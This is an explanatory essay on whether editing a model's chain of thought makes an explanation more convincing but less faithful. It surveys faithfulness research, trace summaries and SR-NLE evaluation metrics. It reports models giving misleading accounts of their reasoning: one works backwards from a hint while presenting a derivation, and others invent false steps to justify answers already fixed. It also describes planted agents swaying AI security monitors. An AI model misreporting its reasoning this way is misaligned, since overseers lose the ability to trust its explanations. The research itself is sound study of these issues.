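# Can editing a reasoning trace make an explanation more convincing but less faithful?

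## Reasoning traces, repairs, and what makes an explanation convincing or faithful

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. On a mathematics problem, it usually contains intermediate results, some checks and sometimes a false start. People read traces to check an answer or to find out how the model arrived at it, and developers collect them to train other models.

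A reasoning trace can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. A human or machine editor may then correct the faulty step and leave the answer unchanged. The corrected text is better reasoning than the original, but the model did not use it to reach the answer, because the correction came afterward. People disagree about whether the corrected text still explains the answer, partly because "explanation" has several meanings.

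### How a model produces a trace and an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model takes all the text so far as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token, adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. Call the question q, the trace r and the answer a. If the trace has n tokens, r₁ to rₙ, the probability of getting this trace and this answer is a product with one factor for each token of the trace and a last one for the answer:

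P(r, a | q) = P(r₁ | q) × P(r₂ | q, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | q, r₁ … rₙ₋₁) × P(a | q, r)

The last factor, P(a | q, r), is the probability of the answer given the question and the whole trace. Commercial providers describe the same order, with reasoning before the answer. OpenAI tells developers that its reasoning models generate reasoning tokens before producing a response. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation page, Claude's thinking comes before the response, and Claude uses it to produce the final answer.

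That last factor specifies what the model had as input, but the model does not necessarily rely on every sentence in it and might give the same answer without a particular line. Each factor in the product also stands for a full pass through the network, and the numerical operations in that pass do not appear in the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that people have nonetheless come to treat traces as "provenance explanations", meaning accounts of the steps by which the model reached its answer. They point to earlier experiments in which traces that meant nothing to a reader still led to correct answers.

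### A repair that leaves the answer alone

A small invented problem is enough to show the difficulty. Pens cost £2 for a pack of 3. Mia buys 12 pens and pays with £10. How much change does she get? Suppose a model writes this trace:

> 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. 4 × £2 = £6. The change is £2.

It then answers £2, which is right, since four packs cost £8. But the multiplication is wrong, and the last line does not follow from it, because £10 less £6 is £4. An editor changes only the £6 to £8. Every line of the trace is now true, and the answer follows.

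This is an answer-fixed repair, in which the editor replaces the trace r with a repaired trace r′ but keeps the answer a, changing the record from (q, r, a) to (q, r′, a). The answer still came from P(a | q, r), the distribution the model computed with the £6 in its input, and no answer has been drawn from P(a | q, r′).

The alternative is to give the model the question and the repaired trace and have it answer again, which produces a regenerated answer, a′. In the pens problem, a′ would very probably also be £2, and the two procedures would then leave the same text. But the model that regenerated its answer had £8 in its input when it wrote £2, while the model whose trace an editor repaired had £6. On harder problems a′ may differ from a, which would show that the correction affected the model's output. An answer-fixed repair cannot show this because it keeps the original answer. Regeneration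 does not guarantee a good explanation either, because the model may have ignored the corrected line just as it may have ignored the faulty one.

### Correct, valid, convincing, faithful

Four properties are at stake in the pens example, and a text can have some of them without the others.

Correctness is a property of the answer alone, so £2 is the right change whatever reasoning precedes it. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its stated premises, which a reader can check without knowing anything about the model. For example, a trace based on misreading the question as packs of 4 would give 3 packs, a cost of £6 and £4 change. That argument is valid given its premise, but the answer is wrong. The original pens trace has the opposite fault, because it reaches the right answer through an invalid argument.

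Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) popularized the distinction between convincing and faithful explanations in this field with *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They took both terms from earlier writers, and their own contribution was to insist that researchers name which of the two they are measuring and measure it separately. One of their examples is a system in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, writes a sentence explaining each decision. The component learns to produce explanations that people find reasonable, but nothing in its training ties an explanation to the decision it accompanies. In another example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with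 an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, extend the two definitions to explanations that language models write about their own answers, including chains of thought. They worry that the demand for user-friendly systems pushes developers to make explanations more plausible, possibly making them less faithful.

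Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, even when raters are asked about faithfulness. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind its decision, but actually highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

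Whether an answer is correct doesn't show whether its explanation is faithful, either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model can give an incorrect answer with a faithful account of how it got there. If a model really did multiply 4 by £2 to get £6, subtract that, and answer £4, a trace recording those steps would be faithful. They add that how convincing an explanation is depends on who reads it. Medical terminology may convince a lay reader, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Similarly, the original trace about the pens may convince a reader who skims it, but it won't convince one who does the multiplication.

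| Property | What it depends on | Original trace (£6) | Repaired trace (£8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The answer alone | Yes | Yes |
| Valid argument | The steps and the answer as written | No, since £10 − £6 = £4 | Yes |
| Convincing explanation | The text and its readers | Only to readers who skip the arithmetic | Probably, to most readers |
| Faithful explanation | The text and the process behind the answer | The text alone cannot settle it | The text alone cannot settle it |

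Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They ask instead for a graded measure, which would let us say that an edit made a trace more or less faithful even if neither version was a perfect account.

Critics of repaired traces tend to call them rationalizations. A rationalization is a set of reasons that someone composed to support an already fixed conclusion and then presented as the reasons that produced it. Whether an explanation fits this definition depends on when the reasons were composed and what was claimed for them, not on how good they are. A doctor who orders a scan on a hunch and later enters sound clinical grounds in the notes as if they had prompted it has rationalized, even if every colleague would accept those grounds.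 Recording a muddled argument that actually led to the scan would not be rationalizing. So even a flawless version of the repaired pens trace could be a rationalization. Showing that it is one requires evidence about how the answer came about and how the editor presents the new text.

How changing £6 to £8 affected the trace's faithfulness depends on how the model got to £2 with £6 on the line above. Several different processes would have produced the same three sentences.

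### Where such editing happens

Developers already edit model reasoning to fit an answer, usually for practical reasons and often openly. In *MIRAMIND*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for reasoning about mental health and trained a model, Mindora, to do well on it. For training material, they first kept only the questions a smaller model had answered wrongly. For each question, they then ran a search in which a model proposed lines of reasoning, a verifier checked them, and the model could back up and try again until it reached a valid solution. From the successful attempts, they kept the content that supported the correct answer.

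The researchers then rewrote the raw search text, which contained self-corrections, speculative branches and abandoned ideas, into a rationale that presents what they call "a single best path". Each rationale has subheadings such as "Symptom Analysis" and "Differential Diagnosis" and ends with a required conclusion that must match the answer field below it. They say they rewrote the text because raw search text is hard to read and can confuse the small models that learn from it, and because visible self-correction and heavy hedging can make the judgement less clear in a mental-health setting.

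This rewriting changes much more than one number. If a search favoured one diagnosis, dropped it and settled on another, the rewritten text goes straight to the second. The new text may well be a better argument, but it omits the part of the search that a clinician would need to judge how close the call had been. Xiao and colleagues score the reasoning of finished models on whether its steps are necessary, coherent, informative and free of contradiction, all of which a judge can assess from the text. They state that such scores do not establish faithfulness to the model's internal computation. Their aim was better training data, and by their measures they got it. Of the three components they tried removing, removing the rewriting hurt Mindora's average rank most.

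A second case comes from a simulation of AI agents that monitor computer security. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) put copies of a small Llama model into groups of mostly twelve, gave them an alert, and had each agent either escalate it for human review or dismiss it. They tested how far a few planted agents that always dismissed the alert could sway the others, which they call honest. In one arm of the study, honest agents could read their partners' one-sentence reasons.

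The editing arose from how the experimenters obtained decisions. The model wrote an action and then a short reason, but the experimenters drew the final action at random, using the model's rescaled probabilities for the two action words. An agent with a 0.6 probability of escalating therefore dismisses four times in ten, even if it has already written a reason for escalating. In the arm with visible reasons, the drawn action contradicted the written reason in 27.2% of 92,874 honest decisions. The experimenters discarded those reasons. The model wrote a new reason to fit the drawn action in 11.0% of the decisions (roughly 10,200), and the reason stayed blank in the other 16.2%. Magistrali and Shani call the regenerated reasons "post hoc justifications".

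Unlike in the case of the pens, the prompt asked for the answer before the reason, so the reason was never a trace leading up to an answer, and the whole sentence changed instead of a single step. The case is valuable because it is known, as it rarely is, that a random draw chose the action and the reason came afterwards. Other agents then received that reason in their memory of the encounter, in the same form as the reasons that had needed no replacement.

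A milder practice, and the most common, is to withhold the whole trace from users, as several large providers do. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens and returns a summary only to developers who request one. Google offers "thought summaries", condensed versions of its Gemini models' raw thoughts, which developers switch on with a setting. Anthropic currently offers no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Users get a summary or, by default on many recent models, an empty field. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* is an exception, since it returns the chain of thought itself alongside the answer.

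A summary has the same structure as a repair, because the model answers from one text and the user reads another, but a summary may keep every error in the original. Anthropic states that a different model writes the summary and that the model that did the thinking never receives it. If a summarizer condensed the pens trace and wrote £8 where the original had £6, it would have made an answer-fixed repair, and a user without the original could not tell. The user also could not test the correction by feeding it back. When a conversation continues, Anthropic's server rebuilds the original thinking from an encrypted copy, and where the visible field was left empty, it ignores any text the user puts there.

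## The case that a repaired trace is a rationalization

On this view, an answer-fixed repair replaces a record, however poor, of how the model reached its answer with an argument for that answer. The editor starts from the answer, finds steps that support it and substitutes them for the model's own. A reader who doesn't know about the edit will assume the new steps led to the answer, and will probably trust them more than the originals because they are better.

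Most of the research supporting this view is not about repairs. Agarwal and colleagues discuss models' explanations of their own answers, and argue that training makes these explanations convincing without making them faithful. Models learn from human text and then from human raters, who reward answers that sound coherent, and neither stage rewards an accurate account of the model's computation. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. A physician finds this sensible, but the model actually relied on factors such as the day of the week of the appointment. If an editor improved the medical reasoning in that explanation, the physician would have even less reason to suspect it.

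Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) also discuss unedited traces in *State over Tokens*. They accept that a trace can read as a valid proof, but deny that the proof has to match the model's computation. They use "rationalization" more neutrally than critics of repairs do, to mean any series of steps that leads to the answer and helps a reader verify it.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come closest to discussing editing. They object to treating traces as thoughts, and warn that "deliberately making them *appear* more human-like is dangerous" because familiar-looking reasoning may lead people to trust wrong answers. Palod and colleagues, from the same group, found this effect in an experiment. *Position* discusses DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model whose traces mixed English and Chinese. Kambhampati and colleagues report that after DeepSeek retrained it on curated English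 traces, its answers became less accurate, while nobody measured any gain in the validity of its traces. Retraining changes how a model writes, which is different from correcting a trace it has finished. They also mention text written afterwards, such as the summaries OpenAI showed in place of its o1 model's hidden traces. They call such text "post-facto" explanation or rationalization and set it aside, noting that people produce it to teach or convince a listener. A repaired trace belongs in this category, although it looks like a raw trace.

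### The answer came first

In the pens problem, the model had already answered £2 when the editor changed £6 to £8. Causes come before their effects, so we know without an experiment that the repaired trace r′, however good it is, cannot have produced the answer a.

Levy and colleagues compare a model's reasoning trace to a whiteboard used by someone whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word, so only the board carries their work forward. A model is in a similar position, since nothing passes from one cycle of its computation to the next except what it can rebuild from the tokens so far. Correcting the board after the person has left the room has no effect on their solution. If someone had corrected it while they were working, they would have continued from the corrected version and might have reached a different answer.

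The steps in a trace may also mean something different to the model that wrote them than to a reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each term is calculated from the earlier ones, so the sixth is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A variant of the program adds 10 to every intermediate number it writes and subtracts 10 from every one it reads. Its trace is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and its answer is still 42. An editor who knew the Catalan numbers would see five errors in that trace and correct them. The edited trace would be mathematically correct, but the program never used it. If the program read the edited trace, it would subtract 10 from each number and report 82.

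It is unclear how closely real traces resemble this. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language may incline models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses. If so, correcting a line would less often turn it into something foreign to the model.

*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning post hoc when its steps are "retroactively constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer" and do not reflect the model's actual causal decision process. A repaired step automatically meets the first condition, but the order of events cannot settle whether it meets the second. Investigators write an accident report after the crash, and the report can still be accurate. So the causal argument rules out presenting r′ as the text the model answered from, which is what readers normally assume about a trace, but it does not show that r′ misdescribes what the model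 did.

To build their benchmark, Shen and colleagues had two annotators label more than 1,000 traces from four models. Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so the annotators relied on clues in the text, such as skipped steps and selective explanations. They classed 41.66% of the unfaithful traces as post hoc and nearly all the others as "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. A competent repair would remove many of the clues the annotators relied on, so they would be more likely to label the trace faithful.

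The annotators also judged 189 traces faithful even though they ended in wrong answers. When a mistaken step accurately describes a mistaken process, correcting the step makes the description inaccurate, and it is hard to deny that the repaired trace is a rationalization.

### What an editor can know from the text

Suppose the editor has the question, the original trace and the answer, but cannot inspect the model. The editor's only clues to the numerical operations that led to the answer are in those three texts, so the repaired trace cannot contain any information about the operations that was not already there.

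Information theory makes this exact. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for somebody who already knows Z. It is never negative, and it is zero when Y adds nothing. The claim about repairs is:

I(C; r′ | q, a) ≤ I(C; r | q, a)

Someone who knows the question and the answer learns no more about the hidden computation from the repaired trace than from the original.

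To derive this, consider how much r and r′ together reveal about C. A standard rule allows the total to be split in either order:

I(C; r, r′ | q, a) = I(C; r | q, a) + I(C; r′ | q, a, r)

I(C; r, r′ | q, a) = I(C; r′ | q, a) + I(C; r | q, a, r′)

The term I(C; r′ | q, a, r) is zero, because the editor worked only from q, r and a, perhaps with some random choices unrelated to C. For somebody who already has those three, r′ adds nothing. Both lines have the same left side, so:

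I(C; r | q, a) = I(C; r′ | q, a) + I(C; r | q, a, r′)

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. It measures the loss, which is how much someone who has only the repaired trace could still learn from the original. If the editor marks the change so that readers can reconstruct the original, the loss is zero.

A hypothetical set of runs on the pens problem shows the loss at its largest. All the runs end in £2. In half of them, the model multiplies correctly and writes £8. In the other half, it recalls the answer from a nearly identical problem in its training data and writes £6 on the way. A reader who knows this pattern gets one bit of information from the figure about which process took place. If an editor changes every £6 to £8, all the traces become identical and that information is lost.

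But an edit can lose information without adding a falsehood. The program's list of 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 carries complete information about its calculation, even though every entry is false as a Catalan number. In the made-up runs, "4 × £2 = £6" and its repair each describe a multiplication that never happened. Cutting the line from every trace would lose the same bit as repairing it, but would remove a false statement from half of them.

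The inequality also concerns averages and an ideal reader who knows how traces and computations are related. Real readers know far less. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people were barely better than chance at identifying which earlier step had influenced a later one. A repair therefore destroys some information that few readers could have used.

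The premise fails if the editor has access to the model. An editor who can inspect its internal activity, or run it on altered traces, may learn things about C that can't be learned from r, and can add them to r′. The term that was zero may then be positive, and the repaired trace may be more informative than the original. An editor who has studied how the model behaves in other runs might also know something that the reader doesn't.

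The original trace is still worth keeping. Levy and colleagues note that a model rebuilds the same internal states each time from the same tokens. A researcher with the model and the original trace can therefore, in principle, reproduce the computation that led to the answer. Running the model on the repaired trace produces a different computation.

### When the answer is wrong

Valid steps from true premises cannot end in a false conclusion. If an answer is wrong and the editor keeps it, no amount of correction will make the whole trace both true and valid. Suppose the pens trace had ended differently:

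> 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. 4 × £2 = £6. The change is £4.

The editor changes £6 to £8, but £10 − £8 is £2 and the trace still ends in £4. Writing "£10 − £8 = £4" only moves the error down a line. Saying that Mia paid with £12 fixes the arithmetic but makes a premise false. A vaguer sentence, such as "After paying for the packs, Mia has £4 left", leaves out the subtraction, and a hurried reader may not notice that it is missing. The error can be fully corrected only by changing the answer, which an answer-fixed repair does not allow.

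The unrepaired trace was more useful than any of these. It contains a multiplication mistake that leads to the last line, so if the model did work that way, the trace shows why the answer is wrong. After the repair, a reader trying to find the cause will look in the wrong place or find nothing.

Some wrong answers follow a trace with no flawed steps. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* describes a test in which five models solved logic problems that used familiar operators under unfamiliar names. In all 31 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors at one level of difficulty, the reasoning was verifiably correct, but the model then gave a different answer from the one its reasoning supported. To make the trace lead to that answer, an editor would have to introduce an error into a correct step.

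This argument doesn't count against repaired traces that reach right answers, since true premises and valid steps can lead to a right answer. It is also weak when the question has no definite answer that a reader could work out. A doctor can often find respectable reasons for two competing diagnoses, and an editor can defend the wrong one without making a visible error.

### Reasoning that models write after the answer

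In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model reasons towards an answer it has already given. Their test, MATCHA, prompts the model with six or eight worked examples that put the answer before the reasoning, so the model also states its answer first and then explains it step by step. The researchers search for small changes to the question that spoil the reasoning but leave the answer right.

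They did this in two ways. First, they inserted stray tokens equal to a fifth of the question's length, then used the model's gradients, which estimate how each possible change would affect its output, to choose more disruptive replacements. They used a second model to filter out replacements that altered the question's meaning. Second, they slightly shifted the numerical vectors that represent the words inside the model, without changing the words themselves. Both methods search for changes that increase L_c − λL_a, where L_c measures how far the reasoning departs from the original, L_a measures the same for the answer, and λ adjusts for their different lengths. They then used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whether the new reasoning was correct.

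The researchers tested five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of arithmetic problems and one set of commonsense questions. The table gives averages over the three sets, as percentages of the questions each model had answered correctly before the tampering. In the remaining cases, the answer became wrong.

| Model | Stray tokens: right answer, wrong reasoning | Stray tokens: both right | Shifted vectors: right answer, wrong reasoning | Shifted vectors: both right |
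|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7 | 56.1 | 15.2 | 29.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 46.0 | 7.1 | 77.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 11.3 | 38.6 | 5.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7 | 54.1 | 8.8 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 11.1 | 42.2 | 15.2 | 30.0 |

The highest single figure was 33.1%, for DeepSeek-R1-7B on commonsense questions with shifted vectors.

The individual failures resemble the pens trace that ends in £4. One question asked how many doughnuts were in each box if 48 filled 4 boxes equally. Stray text had split the "48". Mistral-7B correctly answered 12, but then reasoned that 4 boxes of 4 doughnuts make 16 and that "16 / 4 = 12". Another question asked for the total cost of a $10.22 cat toy and an $11.73 cage. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered $21.95, then misread the toy's price as $10.25, got $21.98, and explained the difference as rounding to the nearest cent. In both cases the answer was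 wrong for the figures in the model's reasoning, and the model used a false step to connect them.

Models don't always cover up such a gap. Asked to add 9, 5 and 2 balloons, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave 16, counted an extra 2 because of a stray word, and then remarked that its calculation came to 18. Llama-3-8B, having answered 15 to a question about puppies, worked out over and over that the number was 12. (12 is right, so this case sits oddly in a list that should contain only correct answers.)

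These numbers need some caution. On one of the arithmetic sets, inserting random tokens without any search made Llama-3-8B produce wrong reasoning with a right answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method. Human annotators disagreed with the GPT-3.5 judge about 20% of the time, which is higher than most of the rates in the table. Jiang and colleagues also take their results as evidence that reasoning and answers are only loosely connected in general, but their design separates the two by putting the answer first. The test does show how reasoning can go wrong when it has to arrive at a given answer. An editor is in the same situation, although a careful editor should do better than a small model reading a garbled question.

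Better editing may not remove the answer's influence, however. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write reasoning towards an answer it could see, and told it not to reveal the answer until the end. With this instruction, the reasoning contained fewer of the answer's words, but the model's predictions of each next token depended more heavily on the answer. Telling a machine editor to ignore the answer might similarly make its dependence on the answer harder to see without reducing that dependence.

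### If the original was already unfaithful

Defenders of repairs can reply that an edit can only make a trace less faithful if the trace was faithful to begin with. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects much of the evidence, of which there is a good deal, that raw traces misdescribe how models reach their answers. In one case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would produce 4. Correcting the arithmetic in that derivation would hardly make it less faithful.

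The reply works best for silent recoveries, in which the model makes an error in the text but reaches the right answer without mentioning it. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) investigated such cases in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, when it should be 13, and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. Changing the 16 to 13 seems to do little harm, because the model evidently went on to use 13. The original pens trace, which gives £6 and then the correct £2, looks like the same kind of case.

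A model's answer may sometimes be settled before the trace begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. But such a trace isn't necessarily unfaithful. In the experiments of *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning came mostly from questions where the model had a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where that belief was weak.

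Warnings from Kambhampati's group support the charge of rationalization, but the group's work also provides some of the best evidence for the reply. They trained models to solve mazes using traces swapped between problems, so that each trace belonged to a different maze from the one in the question. The models still solved new mazes with high accuracy. If a trace's meaning to a reader has so little to do with how the model uses it, correcting that meaning cannot make the trace a much less accurate description. These models were trained specially on mazes, so the result may not carry over to a large model's English traces, but anyone who fully accepts the group's position has little reason to defend the £6 as a report.

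The original trace can still be worth keeping as evidence. A 16 followed by an unexplained 13 shows that the written steps don't fully account for the answer, and Barez and colleagues point out that readers can detect this kind of failure from the text alone. The corrected trace may contain fewer false statements, but its readers no longer have the one sign that the model reached its answer some other way.

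## The case that a repair can make an explanation more faithful

Defenders of repair can accept that an editor who sees only the text is limited, and still argue that an editor with access to the model can find out what the original explanation left out and add it. On this view, an edit guided by evidence about the model makes the explanation more faithful, regardless of how the result reads.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives an editor evidence of how a model reached a wrong answer. Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). It stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI agent investigating the error renamed the parameters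 a and b. An editor could add to the explanation that the model had relied on the parameter names instead of tracing the arithmetic. The explanation would then describe more accurately where the answer came from, but it would be a worse argument for the answer because it reveals a shortcut. An editor who only wanted better reasoning would have no reason to add it.

The experiment identifies something the answer depended on, but not the numerical operations that connected it to the answer. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" in this limited sense, to mean a claim about behaviour that an experiment can check. Most of the evidence that repairs can make explanations more faithful is of the same kind.

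### Revising explanations with SR-NLE

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, automated this sort of revision. Their method, SR-NLE, uses the same language model at every step:

1. The model reads a question and answers it, with an instruction not to explain.
2. It reads the question and its answer, and writes a first explanation, ideally in two short sentences.
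3. It receives feedback on the explanation.
4. It revises the explanation to take account of the feedback, while the answer stays fixed.

The last two steps repeat for up to three rounds. The model gives its answer before it writes even the first explanation, so revising the explanation, unlike repairing a reasoning trace, doesn't replace text that the model used to reach the answer. Wang and Atanasova leave open whether their method would work on chains of thought.

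They compared two forms of feedback. In one, the model critiques its own explanation in ordinary prose, judging whether the explanation reflects its actual reasoning and identifying what is missing. In the other, the model receives the five words in the question that mattered most to its answer and is told to work them in naturally, without listing or quoting them.

Wang and Atanasova obtained these lists in three ways. The simplest was to ask the model to rank the words. The other two used measurements from inside the model. One averaged the final layer's attention weights, which control how much information the model takes from each earlier token when it processes a token. The other, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral stand-in for the input, gradually changes it into the real input, and adds up how sensitive the answer is to each token along the way.

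Both measurements give a number aᵢⱼ for the contribution of input token i to answer token j. A word's score is the sum of these contributions, ignoring their signs, over all the tokens in the word and all the tokens in the answer:

score(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ|

Ignoring the signs prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. But a word that pushed the model away from its answer can then rank as high as one that pushed towards it, and the model revising the explanation receives the word without the direction of its effect.

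### The word-insertion test

Wang and Atanasova measured faithfulness with a counterfactual test from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023). The test changes the question and has the model write the explanation, unlike tests that edit a reasoning trace directly.

One of the original examples describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony orchestra. The model had to decide whether this description implied the sentence "A tall person in a suit", contradicted it or did neither. It chose neither, explaining that not all men are tall. The researchers then changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit". The model changed its answer to contradiction and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The test counts this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

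The overall score is a proportion:

unfaithfulness rate = changed answers whose explanation omits the inserted word ÷ all changed answers

If inserted words change 100 answers and 55 of the new explanations don't mention the inserted word, the rate is 55%. Insertions that don't change the answer aren't counted.

Wang and Atanasova took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ComVE contains pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense. ECQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and e-SNLI contains problems like the one about the suit. They used GPT-4o to make 20 versions of each question by inserting an adjective or adverb, then tested Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and dataset, the insertions changed between 2% and 15% of answers.

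The table gives unfaithfulness rates for those changed answers, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset. For comparison, the researchers had each model write 20 explanations and kept the most representative one.

| Explanation | After one round (%) | After three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation, unrevised | 54.81 | 54.81 |
| Most representative of 20 | 49.74 | 49.74 |
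| Revised after self-criticism | 50.64 | 47.58 |
| Revised with words the model named | 39.01 | 37.23 |
| Revised with words from integrated gradients | 38.80 | 36.30 |
| Revised with words from attention | 38.48 | 36.02 |

The best method cut the rate by 18.79 percentage points, and most of the reduction came in the first round. The size of the effect varied. With words from attention, Qwen's rate on e-SNLI fell from 42.90% to 19.10%, while Mistral's on ECQA fell only from 47.03% to 42.03%.

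### Naming a word without explaining its effect

The score depends on string matching, so an explanation passes if the inserted word appears anywhere in it. "A man in a blue suit is not a tall person" would pass. This explanation is no better than the original at explaining why the model predicted a contradiction, although a reader might suspect that the colour influenced the prediction.

SR-NLE is well placed to benefit from this. The score covers only cases in which the inserted word changed the answer, and any reasonable measure of importance should often rank such a word in the top five. The model is then given the top five words and told to include them. This procedure nearly guarantees a lower rate, whether or not the model describes its reasoning any better. Wang and Atanasova also found that the rate fell as they lengthened the list from one word to nine, which one would expect if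 longer lists simply caught the inserted word more often. A comparison with lists of random words would help to distinguish this effect from a better description of the model's reasoning, but they did not include one.

The source of the words also made little difference. Lists that the model wrote when asked did almost as well as lists from attention, with rates of 37.23% and 36.02% respectively. Wang and Atanasova conclude that models can identify the important parts of a question without special tools. This would help editors who have no access to a model's internals, since using attention improved the rate by only 1.21 points.

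Length alone doesn't account for the improvement. Explanations grew longer in each round, and longer ones are more likely to contain a given word, but self-criticism produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Such an explanation would never omit the inserted word, but the reader couldn't learn from it which words mattered. They argue that a faithful explanation should mention influential words more often than words that made no difference.

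Their alternative measures how much each insertion shifts the model's probabilities, even if the answer stays the same. If P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the insertion, the shift is:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This is called the total variation distance. An insertion that raises the probability of one of two answers from 1% to 49% produces a shift of 0.48, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% produces a shift of only 0.02. The original test would count only the second, because the first doesn't change the favoured answer. Siegel and colleagues calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word, so an explanation can't raise the score by repeating everything.

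The two measures can rank datasets in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, the original test gave an unfaithfulness rate of 24.1% on ECQA and 29.3% on e-SNLI, which makes the ECQA explanations look more faithful. But the correlation was much lower on ECQA (0.083) than on e-SNLI (0.411), because the ECQA explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words had affected the answer. Wang and Atanasova tested SR-NLE on ECQA, among other datasets, so it would be useful to know whether their revised explanations also name more words that made no difference.

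The correlation still relies on word matching. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation would score well if it mentioned the right words in the right cases. Atanasova and colleagues note that an inserted word may work indirectly, by increasing the model's attention to another part of the question. They argue that an explanation should still mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object to such tests more generally. They argue that comparing a model's outputs with one another measures self-consistency, not agreement with the model's internal process.

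The SR-NLE revisions still have modest value. A reader who learns that "blue" mattered knows something true that the first explanation left out, but still doesn't have a description of how the model reached its answer.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is a more demanding standard. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The observer may be a person or another model, and Hong and Roth used both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Mentioning a word is not enough, because the observer has to know how it affects the model's answers.

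By this standard, even an ordinary correction might make a trace more faithful. Suppose Mia pays for her pens with £20 instead of £10. An observer who reads the original trace, which puts the cost at £6, might predict that the model will answer £14. An observer who reads the repaired trace, which puts it at £8, might predict £12. If the model answers £12, the repaired trace led to the better prediction. That trace may misdescribe the run that produced the original answer but correctly describe what the model usually does.

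But the observer might have predicted £12 without reading either trace, since language models usually get such sums right. Researchers therefore measure how much an explanation adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define the normalized simulatability gain as:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) ÷ (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. Either way, the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%, so the explanation eliminated 30% of the observer's errors. A negative gain means the explanation made the observer's predictions worse.

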